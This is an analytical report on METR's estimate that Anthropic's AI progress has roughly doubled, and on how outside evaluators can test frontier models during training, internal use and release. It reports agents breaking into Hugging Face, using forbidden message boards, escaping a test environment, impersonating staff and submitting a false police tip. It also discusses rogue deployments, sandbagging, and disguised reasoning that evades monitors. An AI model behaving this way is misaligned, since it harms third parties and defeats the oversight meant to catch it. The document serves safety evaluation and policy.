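METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November, the same day as its review. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined records of training compute, staff numbers, internal forecasts and test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

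METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a pace of about two years of earlier progress per year.

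Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had also trained three stronger, unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. It finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. They are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

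### How firm the factor of 1.9 is

METR's interval includes the threshold of 2. If we treat the interval as a skewed bell curve with its middle at 1.9, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 40%. That estimate is still too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the construction of the index.

| Estimate of acceleration | Factor |
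|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

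The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. If a point at the top of the index represents four-fifths as much real progress as a point lower down, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would be a real one of about 1.5. According to Brinsa, most of METR's alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the test scores cannot be used to determine which is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer unsolved tasks for placing the newest models on the index.

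The earlier rate of progress is just as disputable. METR warns that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. If the true baseline were 20% higher, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR's lower figure of 1.4, from models of all developers, may have a similar explanation. METR also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The choice of baseline matters even more because Anthropic's rule requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped, which may be faster than the average over the whole earlier period.

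The 1.9 figure may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and that the AECI had at times understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

Anthropic's rule doesn't specify how sure the company must be that AI progress has doubled. If the relative error stays the same as in METR's main analysis, the upper end of the interval reaches 2 when the central estimate is about 1.4, and the lower end reaches 2 when it is about 2.5. A company could act at 1.4 or wait until 2.5 and claim to be following the rule either way. The lower cutoff would have required Anthropic to act by September, when it put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's November estimate would still fall short of the higher cutoff.

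### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It guesses that AI then accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

The published support for that guess is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji,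 and someone who finishes a program 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the experiment to run.

Cotra notes that 12 times is close to her own estimate of how much faster researchers must work. She starts with a range of four to nine times and raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The match is encouraging but is only weak evidence for either figure, because her calculation rests on simple assumptions and the staff may have overestimated their gains.

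She concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She reads it as requiring that progress be about twice the earlier sustained rate and that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's findings fit both requirements. The second is easy to satisfy because Anthropic requires only that AI's contribution be plausible.

Anthropic's wording also supports a stricter reading, because it requires a comparison with the progress the company would expect without AI. Suppose 80% of the added speed comes from AI and 20% from other improvements, such as hiring. Then

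rate without AI = 1 + 20% × (1.9 − 1) = 1.18

acceleration due to AI = 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast as in the past but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be today without AI. For the second figure to reach 2, the measured acceleration would have to be about 2.7. Anthropic gives no formula for the expected rate, so it could defend either calculation. The stricter one isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

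Anthropic also requires that the trend, if it continues, seem likely to accelerate progress further. METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Cotra's argument about easy discoveries is another reason for caution. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI must contribute more and more just to keep progress at the doubled pace. Progress will accelerate further only if the models' contribution grows faster than research becomes harder.

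### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

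Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

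That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding a forecast of a future model's benchmark scores, which would reveal little about how to build the model. Anthropic could also let more people see the evidence without publishing it. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which could let someone outside Anthropic and METR test the conclusions while keeping the methods from competitors.

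METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even so, it publicly contradicted the tone of Anthropic's August report and gave its own figures. The arrangement produced a more informative answer than Anthropic had given alone, but Anthropic controlled the measurements, the access and the published evidence for a rule it must follow.

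### Met by expectation

Anthropic's statements changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it amended the prospectus to add that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

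On 9 November, the day before that announcement, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared first in a prospectus because companies risk legal penalties for misleading investors.

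The word "expect" makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Benchmark scores show the pace of research when the company built the tested models, so a rule that relied on them would always be late. If the pace of progress has doubled, four months of waiting for clearer data allows as much progress as eight months did before.

But Anthropic does not say how soon the expected doubling must come. A company that foresees doubled progress in three months and one that foresees it in three years could both declare the threshold met, or both wait. Outsiders cannot judge the November decision because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. McCandlish had promised an analysis of the company's progress and its position under the policy "in the coming weeks", but the decision came five days later without it.

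Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans for this point include ambitious research on protecting its systems, keeping logs of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and submit reports on all this work for outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of the decision.

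At the end of the month, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. This rule addresses the danger behind the threshold more directly than the six-week pretraining delay announced at the same time. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month, so the 10 November determination cannot have caused it.

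techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure, because the company sets the dates and decides which research counts as safety work. The objection is strong for the 14-day wait, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The wait may also have a modest effect. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every six weeks, it would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for a third of the time, but researchers could presumably continue with the previous model. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

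## Evaluation before, during and after training

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that only its own staff can use. Most outside safety testing has come later, shortly before public release. The American and British government AI safety institutes followed this pattern in their first joint evaluation, in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. In August 2026, the leading companies met White House officials about a framework for government review of the most advanced models before release, according to *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026). Several evaluators want to replace a single check before release with assessment throughout a model's life.

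### Why a release test comes too late

The argument for the change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it for its own work before releasing it.
2. A capable model can do serious harm during that time.
3. A test of the finished model cannot undo this harm and reveals little about how the company supervises the model.
4. Assessment therefore has to begin during training and cover the company's own safeguards.

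Companies use models before releasing them, and these unreleased models might be able to do serious harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, tampering with the training of its successor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an early 2026 study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge, but it did not claim that this had happened.

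Apollo Research also points out that risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators cannot assess these procedures by testing the model alone. A finished model may also recognise more often than an early version that it is being tested, as happened in one OpenAI training run.

Release tests are still necessary, because criminals among the public get access only at release, and a developer may not finish the safeguards meant to stop them until shortly before. The argument supports adding earlier and later checks, which would also relieve the pressure on release tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

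### Harm during tests and training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a message board they were not supposed to use. The test caused the harm, so a later release test could not have prevented it. METR (2026) examined agents' behaviour from 26 June, including activity leading up to the break-in, so close monitoring during the test might have given some warning.

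The same group of agents had used at least ten other websites as message boards between May and July, according to *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (The Indian Express, 2026). Researchers think the agents were working on research questions and had permission only to read the web. Developers therefore need to monitor ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests.

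Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face incident and found that its models had breached three outside organisations. In September it disclosed a fourth breach, which its first review had missed. In that breach, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to real systems during a January test, a month before the model's release, but Anthropic did not find the evidence for about eight months. OpenAI responded much faster when its most advanced model escaped a closed test environment on 20 September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, reports that OpenAI paused the model before it announced the escape, though he criticises the company for burying the news.

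Outside testers had similar problems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the security company gave a fictional target a name that matched a real website, and a few models tried to break into the real site. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI acknowledges that its design choices played some part and urges caution in interpreting the incident. Results from such permissive tests are a poor estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but they show that evaluators should check a test's boundaries before starting.

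In November, Epoch AI reported that agents had probed its website and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data. This happened in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, so at least some evaluators still could not reliably contain the models they tested. Adding more outside evaluators without better containment would create more places where this can happen.

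### Checks from training to release

Before training starts, a developer can write down what it expects the model to be able to do at each stage. During training, evaluators test saved copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and compare the results with the forecast. If the model does much better than expected, the developer can pause training to investigate or strengthen security.

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well but not its dangerous skills, so the checkpoint tests are more useful than the forecasts. But tests scheduled only by compute can be far apart. Suppose a run uses compute at a constant rate for 100 days, and the rule requires a test after every fourfold increase in compute used. If the final test is on day 100, the two before it fall on about days 6 and 25, which leaves 75 days without a test. A rule based on compute therefore also needs a maximum number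 of days between tests.

Checkpoints can also show when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. In an assessment agreed in November 2026, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, alarms from OpenAI's monitors, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Both projects are too new to have shown whether outsiders can find problems that the developer missed.

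A developer can run more tests before its own staff start using a model. An agent that writes training code may have access to valuable data and thousands of chips, so evaluators need to know how it tends to use that access and whether monitors would detect misuse. They can test a monitor by deliberately producing the behaviour it should catch and counting how often it raises an alarm. METR has carried out one such stress test at OpenAI and has provisionally agreed to another.

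According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, because the model had combined large gains in ability with unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that internal checks can change a release decision, although OpenAI was also free to ignore the warning.

### Monitoring and incident reports

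After release, developers can watch for misuse that their tests did not anticipate. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* describes how Anthropic discovered one such case, an espionage campaign whose operators had misused Claude by claiming to be testing clients' defences. Monitoring finds such misuse only once it has begun, and a developer cannot monitor people who run a published model on their own computers.

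Incident reports let other developers and regulators learn from failures. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). But a company can report only what it has noticed, so a deadline would not have revealed Anthropic's January breach any sooner.

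OpenAI's disclosures show that the number of incidents can also make reporting difficult. In September it notified dozens of third parties, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, and it published anonymised summaries. Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of disclosing incidents too slowly, though he accepts that there were too many to sort through quickly. He cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. With that many incidents, a reporting rule has to specify which ones are urgent, or the serious cases will be hard to find among the trivial ones.

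Outsiders sometimes found what companies had not disclosed. Independent researchers traced the messages on the other websites, and the AI evaluator Transluce discovered failed attempts to hack a Canadian government site. Transluce could not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI because it lacked the company's logs. A good investigation needs such records. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

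### A short safety case

A safety case can combine the evidence from all these stages, but it has to state the setting in which the system is meant to be safe. Suppose a company wants its researchers to use a new coding agent for three months on machines without internet access. The company has to show that the agent is very unlikely to work secretly against its instructions, and that staff would catch it in time if it did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims that OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess, which could form the core of such an argument. The evidence and possible failures in the table are illustrative.

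| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and the scores given to the model's attempts | A faulty scorer rewarded cheating that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Red-teaming of several checkpoints | The agent recognised the tests |
| The agent has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs from a small trial with a few researchers | The monitors did not cover every use |
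| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitors with planted examples | The agent does not write its real reasoning down |

The claims depend on one another. Clean logs are good evidence only if the monitors would have caught an attempt. If the agent makes ten attempts and the monitors have an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all ten is one in ten billion. If the agent can disguise its reasoning so that the chance of catching each attempt is only 5%, the chance that they miss all ten is about 60%. A company would greatly overstate its case if it treated the clean logs and the monitors' test results as independent reasons for confidence.

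The stated setting can also be wrong. Irregular believed its test target was fictional, and a safety case for that test would have contained the same mistake. Even a correct description becomes outdated when someone connects the agent to the internet or trains it further. The company should therefore list the changes that would invalidate the case.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims. This is more demanding than asking whether a report seems reasonable, because a single counterexample can disprove a claim. Evaluators still have to find the dangers that the developer did not think to address in its claims.

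### Three levels of access

How well outside evaluators can test a claim depends on how much access they have. The EU's Code of Practice requires giving them "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to three standards named in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the EU Code |
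|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | See all the internal values and train the model further | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or when deployment depends on the results | More innovative processes |

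Evaluators can learn a lot at AL1 if the developer gives them a version of the model without refusals or filters. But they need AL3 to train a copy of the model to check whether it is performing below its ability. By Charnock and colleagues' criterion, AL3 might also suit any test used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since deployment then depends on the result.

They treat testing time as a separate part of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Evaluators with only a few days can run tests they have already built, but have little time to write new ones or try to reproduce a strange result. Full access for less than a week may therefore be less useful than AL2 access for a month.

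### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as its own risk staff. They would be free to publish what they found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

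The negotiations that followed were about who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

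On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and company hardware, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the missing text.

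Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of its own. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has similar publication rights and the widest access.

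OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or it can establish the information independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the report can say so.

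Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised, because each team gets only the access its project needs. That criticism is fair, because a team confined to an agreed question can answer it thoroughly but is less likely to find problems nobody asked about. METR's earlier study at Anthropic also shows that redactions can remove a lot even when evaluators have had wide access.

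### More models than evaluators

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. If each of the 103 to 306 models that Kumar and Manning expect above the EU's compute limit by the end of 2028 needed a study of that size, the studies would take 206 to 612 person-years. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The team would need between five and sixteen years to do these studies, which would cover only one kind of danger. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget.

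Evaluators would have less work if they concentrated on the largest models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Studying all of them would take 28 to 32 person-years, which is still most of the safety team's time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, also wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

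Assigning evaluators to companies instead of models would also help, because a team that already knows a company's systems can follow several models at once. With six people at each of the 5 to 15 providers the EU Code was meant to cover, the work would take 30 to 90 people. But six may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability.

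More money will not quickly solve the shortage. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, but it has to compete with the companies for people who understand frontier models. OpenAI says its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September because it hired new people and existing researchers changed fields.

### Evaluations built by AI

AI systems could ease the shortage if they could design good tests, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This result is less direct evidence because Epoch AI did not report in its summary how many of the tasks involved designing tests.

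Models do better when someone else has defined the problem and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's automated system matched outside testers at attacking the company's biological safeguards, and OpenAI's agents usually succeed at monitoring training runs. It therefore makes sense to let AI search logs and try thousands of attacks, while people decide which dangers to look for and whether a test resembles those dangers.

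Even an unreliable designer could save time if people could quickly reject its bad ideas. If one design in 20 were useful and a reviewer needed an hour for each, a usable test would take 20 hours of expert time on average. METR's result does not yet support even that success rate. Letting a model test its successor is also risky, because the two may share the same blind spots, and a misaligned model could deliberately write easy tests. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk of deliberately easy tests more than the risk of shared blind spots, since developers train on much of the same public text.

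AI-generated tasks also need containment. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police webpage, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. A person who read the task first would probably have stopped the model from carrying it out. Haiku 4.5 was a small model from the previous year, so rules that cover only the newest and largest models would not have covered it.

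### Cost, delay, secrecy and independence

Repeated assessment costs more than one test. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits to investigate 18 days of agents' activity around the Hugging Face attack. That is a large amount for a nonprofit, but Anthropic spent about 25,000 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The time of the company's experts is harder to replace, because outsiders need their help to understand the systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on standard procedures and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

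Delay matters more to companies whose competitors are only months ahead or behind. Five assessments of 20 business days each, run one after another, would take 100 business days, or nearly five months. If four of them take place alongside training and internal use, only the last delays the release. But the model may have changed by the time the early results arrive, so evaluators must repeat the most important tests on the final version. The developer also has to stop if an early result is bad enough.

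Another objection is that more tests help little if none of them predicts behaviour well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a result beyond the test's specific setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, thinks evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents. This is a strong objection to a longer series of artificial tests, but it applies less to logs of internal use and incident reports, which record what models actually did.

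Companies have good reasons to protect some information. Evaluators could work out a model's size from the probabilities visible at AL2, or unintentionally carry ideas to a competitor. They can also be hacked, and METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and limits on what each person may see. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

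Some precautions would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having staff observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Employees may be less frank when a colleague is listening, which is one reason METR asked for private interviews. The ban would protect trade secrets but leave fewer evaluators for each company.

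Conflicts of interest are harder to remove while companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

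METR accepts only free access and computing credits for its risk assessments. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, but a company could still punish criticism by refusing access next time. A law could prevent this by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators, with developers paying into a common fund. The regulator would then need enough experts of its own to tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one.
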